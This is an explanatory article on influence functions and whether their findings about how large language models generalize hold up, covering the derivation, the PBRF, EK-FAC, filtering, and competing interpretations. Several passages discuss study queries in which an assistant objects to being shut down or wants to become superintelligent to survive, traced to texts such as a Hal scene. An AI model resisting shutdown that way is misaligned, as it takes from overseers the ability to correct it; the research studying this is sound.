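# Have influence-function findings about how large language models generalize been validated?

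## How influence scores work and what they estimate

Influence functions are a statistical method for estimating how much one piece of training data contributes to a trained model's behaviour. The method comes from robust statistics, where Hampel described it in 1974. Koh and Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017, and researchers have since used it on large language models. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to make real text more probable. The trained parameters don't record which documents were responsible for which answers, so researchers have to estimate this.

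Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Ruis and colleagues (2025) applied it to models with 7 and 35 billion. Both groups studied generalization, meaning how a model uses its training text to produce answers that the text does not contain. Grosse, Bae and colleagues concluded that larger models draw on more abstractly related documents, and Ruis and colleagues concluded that mathematical reasoning draws on documents that show procedures. Both conclusions rest on lists of documents ranked by influence score, which only approximates what the researchers want to measure and relies on several approximations to do so.

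### From a missing document to a formula

Influence scores estimate how a model would behave if a given document had not been in its training set. The direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without the document and measuring what changed. This takes one full training run per document. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a plain-language summary of the work by Grosse and colleagues, starts from the opposite case, in which the training set holds one more copy of the document, and calls repeated retraining prohibitively expensive. Influence functions use calculus to approximate the effect without retraining.

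Let the training set hold $N$ documents $z_1, \dots, z_N$, let $\theta$ stand for all the model's parameters, and let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on a document, which for a language model is the negative log-probability of its tokens, summed. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\theta^\star = \arg\min_\theta J(\theta), \qquad \text{where } J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta)$$

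Every document has weight $1/N$ in this objective. Now give one document, $z_m$, an extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \big[\, J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m, \theta) \,\big]$$

Statisticians call $\theta^\star(\epsilon)$ the response function. It gives the best parameters for each value of the extra weight $\epsilon$. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the original model, $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes the document by reducing its weight to zero, and $\epsilon = +1/N$ is equivalent to adding a second copy of the document to the training set.

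Computing the whole response function would still mean retraining, but its slope at $\epsilon = 0$ needs only the model already at hand. At a minimum the gradient of the objective is zero. That must stay true as $\epsilon$ changes, so differentiating the condition with respect to $\epsilon$ gives an equation for the slope, with the solution

$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_m, \theta^\star)$$

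Here $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient of the document's loss, the direction in parameter space that raises this loss fastest. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures curvature. The formula uses the inverse of $H$ because a document shifts the parameters less in directions of high curvature, where moving them raises the loss on the rest of the training set more sharply. The first-order approximation treats the response function as a straight line, so the parameters shift by $\epsilon$ times its slope.

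Nobody can interpret a shift in billions of parameters directly, so the last step carries it over to something measurable. A query consists of a prompt and a completion, and the quantity of interest is $f(\theta)$, the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. By the chain rule,

$$f(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) - f(\theta^\star) \;\approx\; -\,\epsilon\; \nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_m, \theta^\star)$$

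With $\epsilon = 1/N$ this is the influence score, the estimated change in the query's log-probability from adding one more copy of the document. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) starts from removing a document and reaches the same expression, because the approximation is linear and has the same slope in both directions. The sign convention varies between papers. When the measured quantity is log-probability, a positive score means the document supports the completion. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) instead measures the loss on a test point, so a positive score means the training example is harmful.

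### The formula on four numbers

For example, suppose a model with a single parameter $\theta$ is trained on four numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss on a number $z$ is half the squared distance, $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\theta^\star = 3$. The second derivative of every loss is 1, so $H = 1$. The gradient of the loss on 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$, so the slope of the response function is $+3$. Removing the 6 means $\epsilon = -1/4$, and the formula predicts that the optimum moves by $-0.75$. It actually moves by $-1$, since the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

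The prediction differs from the true effect because the exact response function, $\theta^\star(\epsilon) = (3 + 6\epsilon)/(1 + \epsilon)$, is curved, and the formula follows its tangent at $\epsilon = 0$. The formula underestimates the effect of removing the 6 and overestimates the effect of adding a second copy, predicting a change of $+0.75$ when the true change is $+0.6$. It still ranks the four numbers correctly, because the true effect of removing each one is 4/3 of the predicted effect. For $N$ numbers the ratio is $N/(N-1)$, so in a model this simple the approximation would be almost exact for a large training set.

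In the same example, let the query be the number 5, with log-probability $-\tfrac12(5 - \theta)^2$ up to a constant. Its gradient at $\theta = 3$ is 2, so removing the 6 should change the query's log-probability by $2 \times (-0.75) = -1.5$. The true change is $-2.5$, which is larger in magnitude partly because the log-probability curves as $\theta$ moves away from 5.

Damping is a constant $\lambda$ added to the curvature before inverting it. With $\lambda = 1$, the slope falls from 3 to $3/(1+1) = 1.5$, and the predicted effect of removing the 6 shrinks from $-0.75$ to $-0.375$, although the true effect is still $-1$. With one parameter, damping shrinks every score by the same factor. With many parameters, it shrinks effects more in directions with lower curvature, so it can also change how the scores rank. At $\lambda = 1$, a direction with curvature 1 keeps half its effect, while a direction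 with curvature 0.01 keeps about one per cent.

### Why neural networks need a different question

The derivation assumed that one best setting of the parameters exists and that training found it. But a neural network usually has many settings with equally low loss. The curvature is zero along the directions that connect them, so $H$ has no inverse. "The parameters that training would have reached without this document" is also ambiguous, because retraining from a new random start and continuing from the current parameters can lead to different settings.

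Developers also tend to stop training before reaching a minimum, to save money or prevent overfitting. The gradient is then not zero, so the first step of the derivation fails, and the curvature can be negative in some directions. Retraining results become hard to interpret as well. Suppose that training on the four numbers had stopped at 2.5 on its way to 3. If someone then deletes the 6 and trains to the end, the parameter settles at 2, a change of $-0.5$. That change combines $-1$ from the deletion with the $+0.5$ that further training would have produced without it.

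Practitioners get round the missing inverse with two substitutions. They replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but treats the outputs as a linear function of the parameters. Its curvature is never negative. Then they add damping, and $G + \lambda I$ always has an inverse. These look like numerical repairs. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that they change what the formula estimates. The new target is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the solution of this problem:

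$$\theta^s(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{L_i}\big(h(\theta, x_i),\, h(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \;+\; \epsilon\, L(z_m, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

The symbol $\theta^s$ without an argument is the vector of parameters at which training actually stopped, and $h(\theta, x_i)$ is the network's outputs on training input $x_i$.

The first term replaces the training loss. $D$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new outputs lies above a straight-line extrapolation from the old ones. It penalizes any change in the model's current predictions on its training data. Bae and colleagues point out that, for commonly used losses, this amounts to training on the model's own predictions as soft targets instead of the original labels. The second term is the extra weight on the document, as before. The third penalizes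 distance from the current parameters, and its strength $\lambda$ is the damping constant that was introduced to help invert a matrix.

Both penalties are zero at $\theta^s$ and never negative, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes. So $\theta^s$ is the minimum at $\epsilon = 0$ by construction, whether or not training had finished, and the derivation goes through again:

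$$\frac{d\theta^s}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_m, \theta^s)$$

In the four-number example, with $\lambda = 1$ and training complete at 3, the PBRF for removing the 6 moves the parameter by about $-0.43$. The damped formula's estimate of $-0.375$ is much closer to that than to the $-1$ that retraining produces. Bae and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks, where influence estimates tracked the PBRF much better than they tracked retraining.

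The PBRF addresses a more local question than the original one: how a finished model would change if one document were given slightly more or less weight, while the model's other predictions and its parameters stayed close to where they are. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), a document scores high under this reading when extra weight on it raises the target quantity while requiring relatively little change in the model's existing behaviour. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which the model can accommodate a document only by giving up predictions it otherwise makes consistently, and incurs a large penalty for doing so. A document could matter a great deal early in training, by setting off the formation of some internal mechanism, yet have little effect on a calculation around the final parameters.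 Grosse and colleagues likewise expect influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits and global rearrangements of a model's representations.

### EK-FAC, or how to invert a matrix that nobody can store

The matrix $G$ has one row and one column per parameter, so for 52 billion parameters it has about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. Older implementations avoid writing out the matrix by approximating the product they need with an iterative method called LiSSA. This often takes thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient, and must be rerun for every query. Grosse and colleagues used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), an approximation that requires less compute, which George and colleagues had published in 2018.

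Grosse and colleagues first reduced the set of parameters by computing influence only through the weights of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers and holding all other parameters fixed. A transformer, the architecture of current language models, alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately. The researchers chose the MLP weights because they make up most of the parameters and earlier work had located factual knowledge there. They acknowledge that this restriction probably misses some patterns of influence.

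EK-FAC then treats the layers as separate by setting all curvature between weights in different layers to zero, which leaves one block per layer. This also makes the influence score a sum of contributions from individual layers, so researchers can see which part of the network a document acts through.

Each block is still far too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries. For a single token, however, the gradient of the layer's weights is a product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient arriving at its outputs. If we assume that these two vectors are statistically independent, we can replace the block with the Kronecker product of two small matrices, which gives the method its name. One matrix contains the average products between pairs of inputs, and the other contains the average products between pairs of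 output gradients. In the example, the two matrices have 17 million entries together, and inverting them is enough to invert their Kronecker product.

The independence assumption is crude, and the eigenvalue correction removes part of the resulting error. The two small matrices define a set of perpendicular directions in the layer's parameter space (the eigenvectors) and assign a curvature (the eigenvalue) to each. EK-FAC keeps the directions but re-estimates the curvatures by projecting sampled gradients onto each direction and averaging the squares. In a transformer, the gradient for a document is a sum over its tokens. The new estimate uses this full sum, while the calculation behind the two small matrices treats tokens as independent. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues had to split the blocks within each layer further to save memory.

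It is unclear how much the correction matters. Sindlinger and colleagues compared scores with and without it on a small GPT-2-type language model, and the two rankings correlated at 0.97 or above. EK-FAC is still commonly used. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), for example, fits separate blocks for the MLP layers in the same way.

Damping is easy to add at this stage because it only raises every eigenvalue by $\lambda$. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ in each layer to a tenth of that layer's mean eigenvalue. Directions with curvature far below $\lambda$ are then treated as if their curvature were about $\lambda$, which limits how far a document can move the model along them.

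### Which documents receive a score

To score documents for a query, the method multiplies the query's gradient by the inverse curvature matrix once, then takes the dot product of the result with each candidate document's gradient. The dot products take little compute, but computing the gradients for a whole pretraining corpus costs as much as pretraining did, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars. A naive implementation would incur that cost again for every query. Both of their methods for reducing this cost leave most of the corpus unscored.

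One remedy is to pre-filter by word overlap. TF-IDF, a standard information-retrieval technique, rates a document by the tokens it shares with the query and gives rare tokens more weight. Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores only for the 10,000 documents with the highest TF-IDF rating for a query. This biases the results in a way that matters for their main finding, because a document that treats the query's theme in different words may never enter the candidate set, so the filter can hide an abstract relation. When two queries turn up different documents, the cause may also be the filter rather than the model.

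Query batching removes the need for the TF-IDF filter. A document's gradient does not depend on the query, so one pass over a large random sample of documents can score them for many queries if all the query gradients fit in memory. Grosse and colleagues approximated each query's gradient matrix with 32 pairs of vectors (a rank-32 approximation), which let them hold hundreds of query gradients in memory. On the 52-billion-parameter model, the compressed and full scores correlated closely. From the distribution of scores in a first scan, they estimated that for most queries, about 5 million unfiltered documents would contain as many highly influential ones as the filter had found. They then scanned at least 10 million. That is still a fraction of the corpus, and they think they probably missed documents with more influence than any they report.

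Sindlinger and colleagues give some reason for caution about the compression. On their much smaller model, batched scores agreed only partly with two other ways of applying the same curvature, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.75. They treat this comparison as a rough indication, since it used 16 query pairs for each grammatical phenomenon. Despite these differences in ranking, the batched scores were at most 6 percentage points behind the best scheme at placing relevant sentences in the top ten.

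### Reading the size of a score

In these studies, a document is a 512-token passage, and its score refers to the entire completion. Grosse and colleagues interpret a score of 1 to mean that one more copy of the document would raise the completion's log-probability by 1, which multiplies its probability by $e$, or about 2.7. With a score of 0.1, the probability would be multiplied by about 1.1, rising from one in a million, for example, to roughly 1.1 in a million.

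Scores above 0.1 were rare. In the distributions they plotted for eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, no document reached 1. A completion of a sentence or more carries far more information than that, so no single document in their scan can account for it, and even the top-ranked one is a small contributor by these estimates. They infer that the model learned such completions from the combined effect of many documents, and Anthropic describes the influence as diffuse in its summary.

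A score can be read as the effect of adding one more copy of a document only if it includes the factor $1/N$, the weight of a single document. The scoring formula that Grosse and colleagues print for their language models omits this factor, so their scores can be read this way only if the reported numbers include it. Sindlinger and colleagues explicitly drop it because it is a constant and cannot change a ranking. They also scale all gradients to the same length, which makes the score a measure of similarity between −1 and 1. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) divides by the size of each training gradient so that sentences with large gradients do not dominate. Neither kind of normalized score can be converted into a change in log-probability or compared in size with the figures of Grosse and colleagues.

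Many of the queries in the 2023 study, including the one in which an assistant objects to being shut down, came from conversations with an assistant that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on human preferences. But Grosse and colleagues computed influence on pretrained models, all of them smaller than the one behind that assistant. They describe their results as showing which documents helped to put a response into the model's repertoire before fine-tuning, and they leave open why the assistant gave that response rather than another.

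## The finding that larger models draw on more abstract documents

Grosse and colleagues reported that the documents with the highest influence scores relate to the query more abstractly as models grow. For their smallest model, these documents tended to share words or short phrases with the query but not its subject. For their largest model, they tended to share a theme, method or situation with the query but few words. For the query in which an assistant objects to being shut down, for example, the top documents changed from texts containing the phrase "continue existing" to texts about survival and humanlike machines.

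Anthropic's summary explains how a ranked list of training documents could be evidence of how a model generalizes. If a model answered by splicing together passages from its training text, the top-ranked documents should express nearly the same thoughts as the answer. Top documents that match the answer only in theme would suggest that the model has acquired higher-level concepts. This argument holds only if the documents with high scores are ones the model actually learned from.

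### Four models and 29 queries

The four pretrained models have about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic developed them for research, and they are not the models behind Claude, its commercial assistant. Most of the results below come from the unfiltered scans of at least 10 million documents.

The paper prints 29 queries. Seven complete a simple fact, such as what water is composed of, and six continue a famous quotation. Five involve mathematics, programming or physics, and two involve translation between English and Mandarin. In six more, an assistant discusses its goals, its design or a plan for making paperclips. The last three are a prediction about technology, a coded message and a deliberately false answer about Canada.

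The larger, fine-tuned assistant wrote many of the longer completions, and the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, may be unable to solve a word problem that the assistant solved. The small model's influence scores then show which documents would make the assistant's answer more probable, even if the small model would rarely produce that answer itself.

### What ranked high at 810 million and at 52 billion parameters

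In the trade query, a user tells the assistant that it has separate modules for helpfulness and harmlessness, and proposes that they take turns making small sacrifices. The assistant refuses, partly because such deals encourage "a race to the bottom". For the 810-million-parameter model, the paper shows a comment about parody and misinformation that happens to contain the same phrase. For the 52-billion-parameter model, it shows an article on designing the objectives of AI agents. The article describes a cleaning robot that damages the floor by trying a wire brush on a stain, and suggests adding reward signals that keep an agent from catastrophic actions. It shares the query's general subject but doesn't mention modules that bargain with each other.

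In the neurosemantic_facutitious query, a user claims to have a condition that makes true statements read as false, asks for false answers because of it, and then asks who the prime minister of Canada is. The assistant names Justin Bieber and says he has made Nickelback the official government band and replaced hockey with ball-in-a-cup. For the smallest model, all of the top 50 documents contain keywords such as "Nickelback", and the one shown in the paper is about remixing a Nickelback song. Grosse and colleagues describe the largest model's top 50 as political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures or cartoon characters. The one they show imagines Brexit among the townships of a small island, with border walls and a trade deal with North Korea. They think this suggests that only the larger model can generalize the abstract context of parody. The evidence is broader than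 for the trade query because they characterize 50 documents at each size.

For mathematics, the researchers took problems from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems. In the query math_clips, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the completion works out the total of 72. The document shown for the smallest model is a legal text about an elevator accident, which discusses whether the clips on a hoist count as safety devices. The researchersskipped five documents that only repeat tokens such as "add" before choosing it. The top document for the largest model is a transcript of someone solving a trigonometry problem. The second, which the paper presents as its main illustration, explains the friendship paradox by adding up how many friends each of four girls has and taking averages. It contains worked arithmetic, but some surface overlap remains because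 it shares the word "friends" with the query.

The binary_search query contains the first lines of binary search, a standard search algorithm, in Python, for the model to complete. Grosse and colleagues replaced the variable names with single letters so that they wouldn't reveal what the code does. For the smallest model, the paper shows a document that repeats the tokens A, B and C. For the largest model, it shows a Java implementation of binary search with ordinary variable names. This document ranked third, and the researchers chose it because they found it interesting. The two ranked above it are Python code with if-else statements and a sorting algorithm in Java.

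For the query asking how inflation is usually measured, the documents differ little between model sizes. Those for both the smallest and the largest model state that the usual measure is the Consumer Price Index. Grosse and colleagues say that for simple factual queries, the top 100 documents often contain the needed information at every model size. So their claim about abstraction mainly concerns queries that call for reasoning, code or a particular style of answer.

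The influence scores of the displayed documents also differ between the two sizes:

| Query | Score at 810 million | Score at 52 billion |
|---|---|---|
| trade | 0.681 | 0.126 |
| neurosemantic_facutitious | 2.570 | 0.096 |
| math_clips | 0.411 | 0.081 |
| binary_search | 0.149 | 0.015 |
| inflation | 0.122 | 0.055 |

The smaller model's document has the higher score in every row, by a factor of 2 to 27. The two columns may not be on the same scale, because the damping depends on each model's own curvature, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that single documents matter more to the small model. Some of the small model's scores are also hard to take literally. For a word problem about a babysitter's pay, the top document at 810 million parameters is a text on German politics with a score of 9.9. If that score were a change in log-probability, one more copy of the text would make the correct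 working about 20,000 times as probable.

### What outside readers found in the lists

The displayed examples are a small part of each list, so Grosse and colleagues hired crowdworkers through Surge AI to read the top six documents for each of seven queries, for models with 810 million, 6.4 billion and 52 billion parameters. The workers summarized each document and described how it related to the query. They saw only the pairs of texts and didn't know which model's list a document came from. They found a majority of the documents relevant.

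Workers were told that the excerpts may have influenced a chatbot and were asked how. This made it easier to find a connection, although workers could also report that a text seemed irrelevant. One worker, given JavaScript code for the babysitting problem, suggested that the code's dollar signs might have matched the dollar amounts in the answer. The lists also include documents that the researchers' own filter marks as spurious because nearly all of their influence falls on a few tokens.

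Some of the summaries fit the claim well. For the babysitting problem, the other five documents at 810 million parameters are all source code. At 6.4 billion, five of the six documents involve some calculation, and at 52 billion, four contain word problems. For binary_search, the smallest model's list includes texts about erectile dysfunction medication and festivals in Azerbaijan, while all six documents for the largest model are code.

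Other queries show no such progression. For a query about who the first president of the United States was, all six documents at 810 million parameters concern presidents or candidates, and four mention George Washington. At 52 billion, the top document is speculation about the television series *Doctor Who*, another is about Islamic education and halal food, and only two identify Washington as the first president. For a query about where a bullet goes without gravity or air resistance, one worker reports that the smallest model's top document contains the question word for word and that most of the others discuss bullets or motion. At 6.4 billion parameters, the list includes Bitcoin and two texts on rowing machines, and at 52 billion most of the documents are about physics again. The trend looks real for several of the seven queries, but these lists don't show relevance rising steadily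 with each increase in size.

### Scoring the same documents in Korean and Turkish

The cross-lingual test relies less on interpreting the documents. For each of the four models, Grosse and colleagues selected the ten English documents with the highest scores for two English queries, the shutdown query and the one on the composition of water. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish by hand and scored the same documents again. An English document shares almost no words with a Korean or Turkish query, so surface overlap can contribute little to the new score.

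For the 810-million-parameter model, the English documents had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew with each increase in model size and was clearly visible at 52 billion parameters. The paper shows this result as shaded grids and doesn't give numbers for how much of the original influence remains after translation.

A weakness of the test is that it scores each model on its own top ten documents. The smallest model's documents for the shutdown query matched it through English phrases, so little in them could carry over to Korean. Scoring one fixed set of documents on all four models would separate a change in the model from a change in the documents. The problem is less serious for the water query, since even small models tend to rank documents with the right information highly for simple facts. The loss of influence at 810 million parameters therefore suggests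 that the small model represents the fact separately in each language, or that it hardly knows the other languages at all. Two queries with ten documents each are still a narrow basis for a general claim about languages.

### Which layers carry the abstract matches

Grosse and colleagues divided the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model into nine blocks to see where in the network influence arises. They averaged each block's contribution over the top 500 documents for each of 50 randomly selected queries, and found that influence was spread almost evenly across the blocks.

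The distribution of influence across layers varied by query. For famous quotations and simple facts, influence was concentrated in the upper layers, close to the model's output. For mathematics, code and translation, it was concentrated in the middle layers. For queries in which an assistant plays a role, it was mostly in the middle layers, with some in the lower and upper layers. The 810-million-parameter model showed roughly similar patterns, except that it had no clear pattern for mathematics and code. The researchers suggest that this is because the smaller model generalizes less well in those areas.

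They then recomputed the rankings with only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers, using the 10,000 highest-scoring documents from the original scans. For the inflation query, the top documents for the lower and upper thirds both contain the phrase "Consumer Price Index". The top document for the middle third discusses other economic indicators, such as the trade deficit and consumer confidence, without using that phrase. In another query, an assistant says it wants to become superintelligent to "survive and thrive". The upper third gives a text on business organizations that uses the same phrase, and the lower third gives one that mentions "superintelligent video". The middle third gives an essay arguing that a machine with any fixed purpose will want to preserve its own existence.

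This comparison keeps the model and the pool of documents the same, whereas the comparison between model sizes changes the model. It shows that the mix of layers in an influence score can determine whether documents with surface overlap or an abstract relation rank highest. Grosse and colleagues conclude that earlier studies probably missed important patterns because they often computed influence only through the last layer to save compute. Their own layer profiles cover only the MLP weights, so they may also be incomplete.

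### How concentrated the influence is

A model could in principle take each answer from a handful of documents, or from millions that each contribute almost nothing. To find out where their models lay, Grosse and colleagues examined the highest 500 scores from a scan of about 5 million documents on the 52-billion-parameter model. They tried several standard distributions, and a power law gave the best fit for most queries. Under a power law with exponent $\alpha$, the share of documents in the tail that score above $x$ is

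$$P(\text{score} > x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha - 1)}$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the score at which the tail begins. (The paper prints $\alpha$ in place of $\alpha - 1$, but its statements about the distribution's moments are correct only for the version given here.) For the shutdown query, $\alpha$ was 2.28. Each doubling of the score then leaves about 41 per cent of the documents above the line, a much slower decline than in a bell curve.

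When $\alpha$ is below 3, the fitted distribution has an infinite standard deviation, and rare documents with very high scores dominate. If the fit for the shutdown query also held outside the scanned sample, a scan ten times as long would typically find a top score about six times as high, so a larger search could change the published lists substantially. However, a goodness-of-fit test rejected the power law for two of the eight queries examined, including the water query, and was borderline for a third.

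For the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1 per cent of documents accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of all positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues call this a very crude measure. It counts only positive scores, which inflates the total if many small scores are random and would largely cancel out, so they suspect that the true concentration is higher. The scan covered several million documents, though, so 1 per cent is still tens of thousands, far too many for an answer to be spliced together from a few passages.

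The researchers also checked whether their method could detect copying when it occurs. They ran the six famous quotations through the unfiltered scan, and for every model they investigated, the top 100 documents all contained nearly identical passages. The method therefore ranks literal matches first for the largest model when the answer is a memorized text, which makes it harder to argue that large models appear abstract only because their scores are insensitive to wording. For ordinary answers from the assistant, the researchers searched the documents with the most word overlap and found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph. They allow that the model may have memorized text in subtler ways that they could not detect.

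### What the authors claimed and where they drew limits

Among their main findings, Grosse and colleagues write that "larger models consistently generalize at a more abstract level than smaller models", with role-playing, programming, mathematical reasoning and generalization across languages as examples. In their introduction, they write more cautiously that larger models "typically" do so. The weaker wording fits the crowdworkers' summaries better. They present the examples as qualitative observations, and they don't define a measure of abstraction or test whether it rises with model size. They also report one striking failure to generalize, where influence falls to near zero when a document gives the key phrases in the opposite order from the query.

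The researchers note that the largest of their four models was far smaller than the leading models of 2023. Because the patterns changed so much between 810 million and 52 billion parameters, they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the full-sized model behind the assistant. They call extending the method to fine-tuning an important next step. They also stress that the lists are often diverse, so a single vivid example can't explain an answer.

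Uncertainty about the influence scores also limits the finding. Grosse and colleagues discarded documents whose influence fell almost entirely on a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They did not know whether such documents reflected an error in the algorithm or a real pattern of influence. They compared their estimates with the PBRF for small networks and for the 810-million-parameter model, but not for the larger language models on which the claim about abstraction depends. They say they did not address how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they ultimately wanted to understand. They also did not retrain any model to test whether the larger models acquired their abilities from the highest-ranked documents.

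## Three ways to read the findings

Researchers disagree about what can be concluded from a list of documents ranked by influence score. For the query in which an assistant objects to being shut down, the top document for the 52-billion-parameter model is a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. The generalization reading is that the model learned to give such answers partly from scenes like this one. The update reading is that extra weight on the scene would now make the finished model more likely to object, whatever part the scene played in its training. The unreliability reading is that the scores contain too much error to support either conclusion.

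### The rankings show how large models generalize

Grosse and colleagues studied training data because many explanations fit any answer a model gives. The model could be reciting memorized text or solving a problem creatively. In an extreme case, it could be giving the answers users expect from a harmless assistant without sharing human values, though they consider this very unlikely for the models of the time. They expect the most influential documents to help distinguish between these explanations.

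*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) describes what to expect at each end of the range. A model that retrieves its reasoning steps should depend heavily on a few documents that contain them and very little on most others. If the model has learned a general method instead, it should draw on many more abstractly related documents, each contributing a little to many different questions. The paper's influence scores looked more like those expected from a general method, since a document often had a similar influence on different questions from the same mathematical task.

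The main argument for this reading is that random error would be unlikely to rank the same documents highly for two questions with different numbers. It would also be unlikely to make the top-ranked documents shift, as models grow, from sharing a query's phrases to sharing its themes, in queries as different as role-play and code.

But a consistent bias in the method could produce these findings. Questions from one task tend to share instructions and layout as well as a procedure, so a document that influences them all similarly could be contributing to any of the three. All the scores also rely on the same approximations, so agreement between queries is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. The trend with model size was less steady in the crowdworkers' summaries than in the examples the 2023 paper shows.

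Ruis and colleagues mostly write that their findings "suggest" or "indicate" a general strategy, although their title says that procedural knowledge "drives" reasoning. They have some evidence from retraining. When they removed high-scoring documents from the data used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. But their conclusion is about pretraining, and they did not repeat the test by removing documents from the pretraining data.

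### The rankings show how a finished model would respond to an update

By 2022, several studies had found that influence scores often predict leave-one-out retraining poorly in neural networks. Bae and colleagues looked for the reason by going from retraining to the influence estimate one change at a time. This split the mismatch into five components:

| Component | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining from the original random start and continuing from the trained parameters |
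| Proximity gap | Continuing freely and continuing with a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters |
| Non-convergence gap | Continuing on the real targets and continuing on the model's own predictions |
| Linearization error | The PBRF and its straight-line approximation |
| Solver error | An exact and an approximate solution of the resulting equations |

Bae and colleagues distinguish gaps, which arise because the two results measure different quantities, from errors, which arise because the method computes its own quantity inexactly. In their experiments, gaps accounted for most of the mismatch. Only errors separate an influence estimate from the PBRF, and in most of the neural networks they were at least ten times smaller than the gaps. The paper concluded that influence functions were giving "accurate answers to a different question".

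These experiments support the update reading mainly for small networks, and the only language model tested had two layers. In the main comparison, the researchers removed one random example at a time. When they removed larger shares of a small image classifier's training data, the linearization error rose sharply. This matters because the claims about abstract documents and about procedures concern whole kinds of text, which may include thousands of documents.

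*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) gives a more general argument for the update reading. Someone who has only the finished model can measure how sensitive it is to a document now, but not what the document contributed during training. The paper therefore proposes further training as the standard of comparison. One copy of the finished model is trained further on the full data, another on the data without the document, and the two results are compared. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* likewise treats a score as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, rather than as a direct prediction of retraining without it.

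On this reading, the finding about model size is still relevant to generalization. If extra weight on the Hal scene makes a large model more likely to object to being shut down, the model can apply something from one text to a situation described in other words. A small model may lack this form of generalization. But it doesn't follow that the large model originally learned to object from scenes like this one.

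Grosse and colleagues hold parts of both positions. They set out to measure how a model's behaviour would change if a document were added to its training set, but accept that their scores approximate the PBRF instead. Their case for using the scores to study generalization therefore depends on the PBRF capturing enough of what happens in training, and they left open whether it does.

### Whether the PBRF is the right thing to measure

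The LessWrong forum post *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* accepts the analysis by Bae and colleagues and asks what the scores are then useful for. Its author knew of almost no outside validation for neural networks at the time, beyond lists that look reasonable and the detection of mislabelled examples. In the mislabelling test that the post describes, a tenth of the labels in a set of handwritten digits were changed, and the tenth of the images that the scores marked as most suspicious contained about 60 per cent of the wrong labels.

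Bae and colleagues cite such uses as a reason not to require exact leave-one-out results. Finding a wrong label only requires odd examples to stand out, but explaining where a model's reasoning or its objections to shutdown came from requires more. The forum post's author would use influence functions to form hypotheses about how changing the training data would affect behaviour, but saw no strong evidence that they could predict the effect reliably. A later edit adds one correct prediction, about word order.

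A commenter on the post pointed out that a model that learned a text and was later pushed to do badly on it is different from a model that never learned it. In the shutdown example, the PBRF for removing the Hal scene penalizes changes to the model's other predictions, so it tends to leave in place anything else the scene helped the model learn.

In another discussion on the forum, a reader asked why anyone who wants to interpret a model should care about the PBRF, since they want to know what retraining would do. The respondent conceded that the PBRF misses abrupt changes during training, but defended the local estimate as a way to find out what kind of information a model extracts from text like the document. The respondent cited the pattern across model sizes as a sign that this works. This defense relies on the pattern being real, so it doesn't help validate the pattern.

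### The rankings are too unreliable to support either conclusion

The best-known argument for doubting the accuracy of influence estimates predates the studies of large language models. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) argued that the quality of the estimates depends strongly on a network's depth and width, on the penalty that training places on large parameters, and on the choice of test point. They found the estimates fairly accurate in shallow image classifiers and often wrong in very deep and wide ones. If accuracy kept falling as networks grew, one would expect poor estimates for models with billions of parameters.

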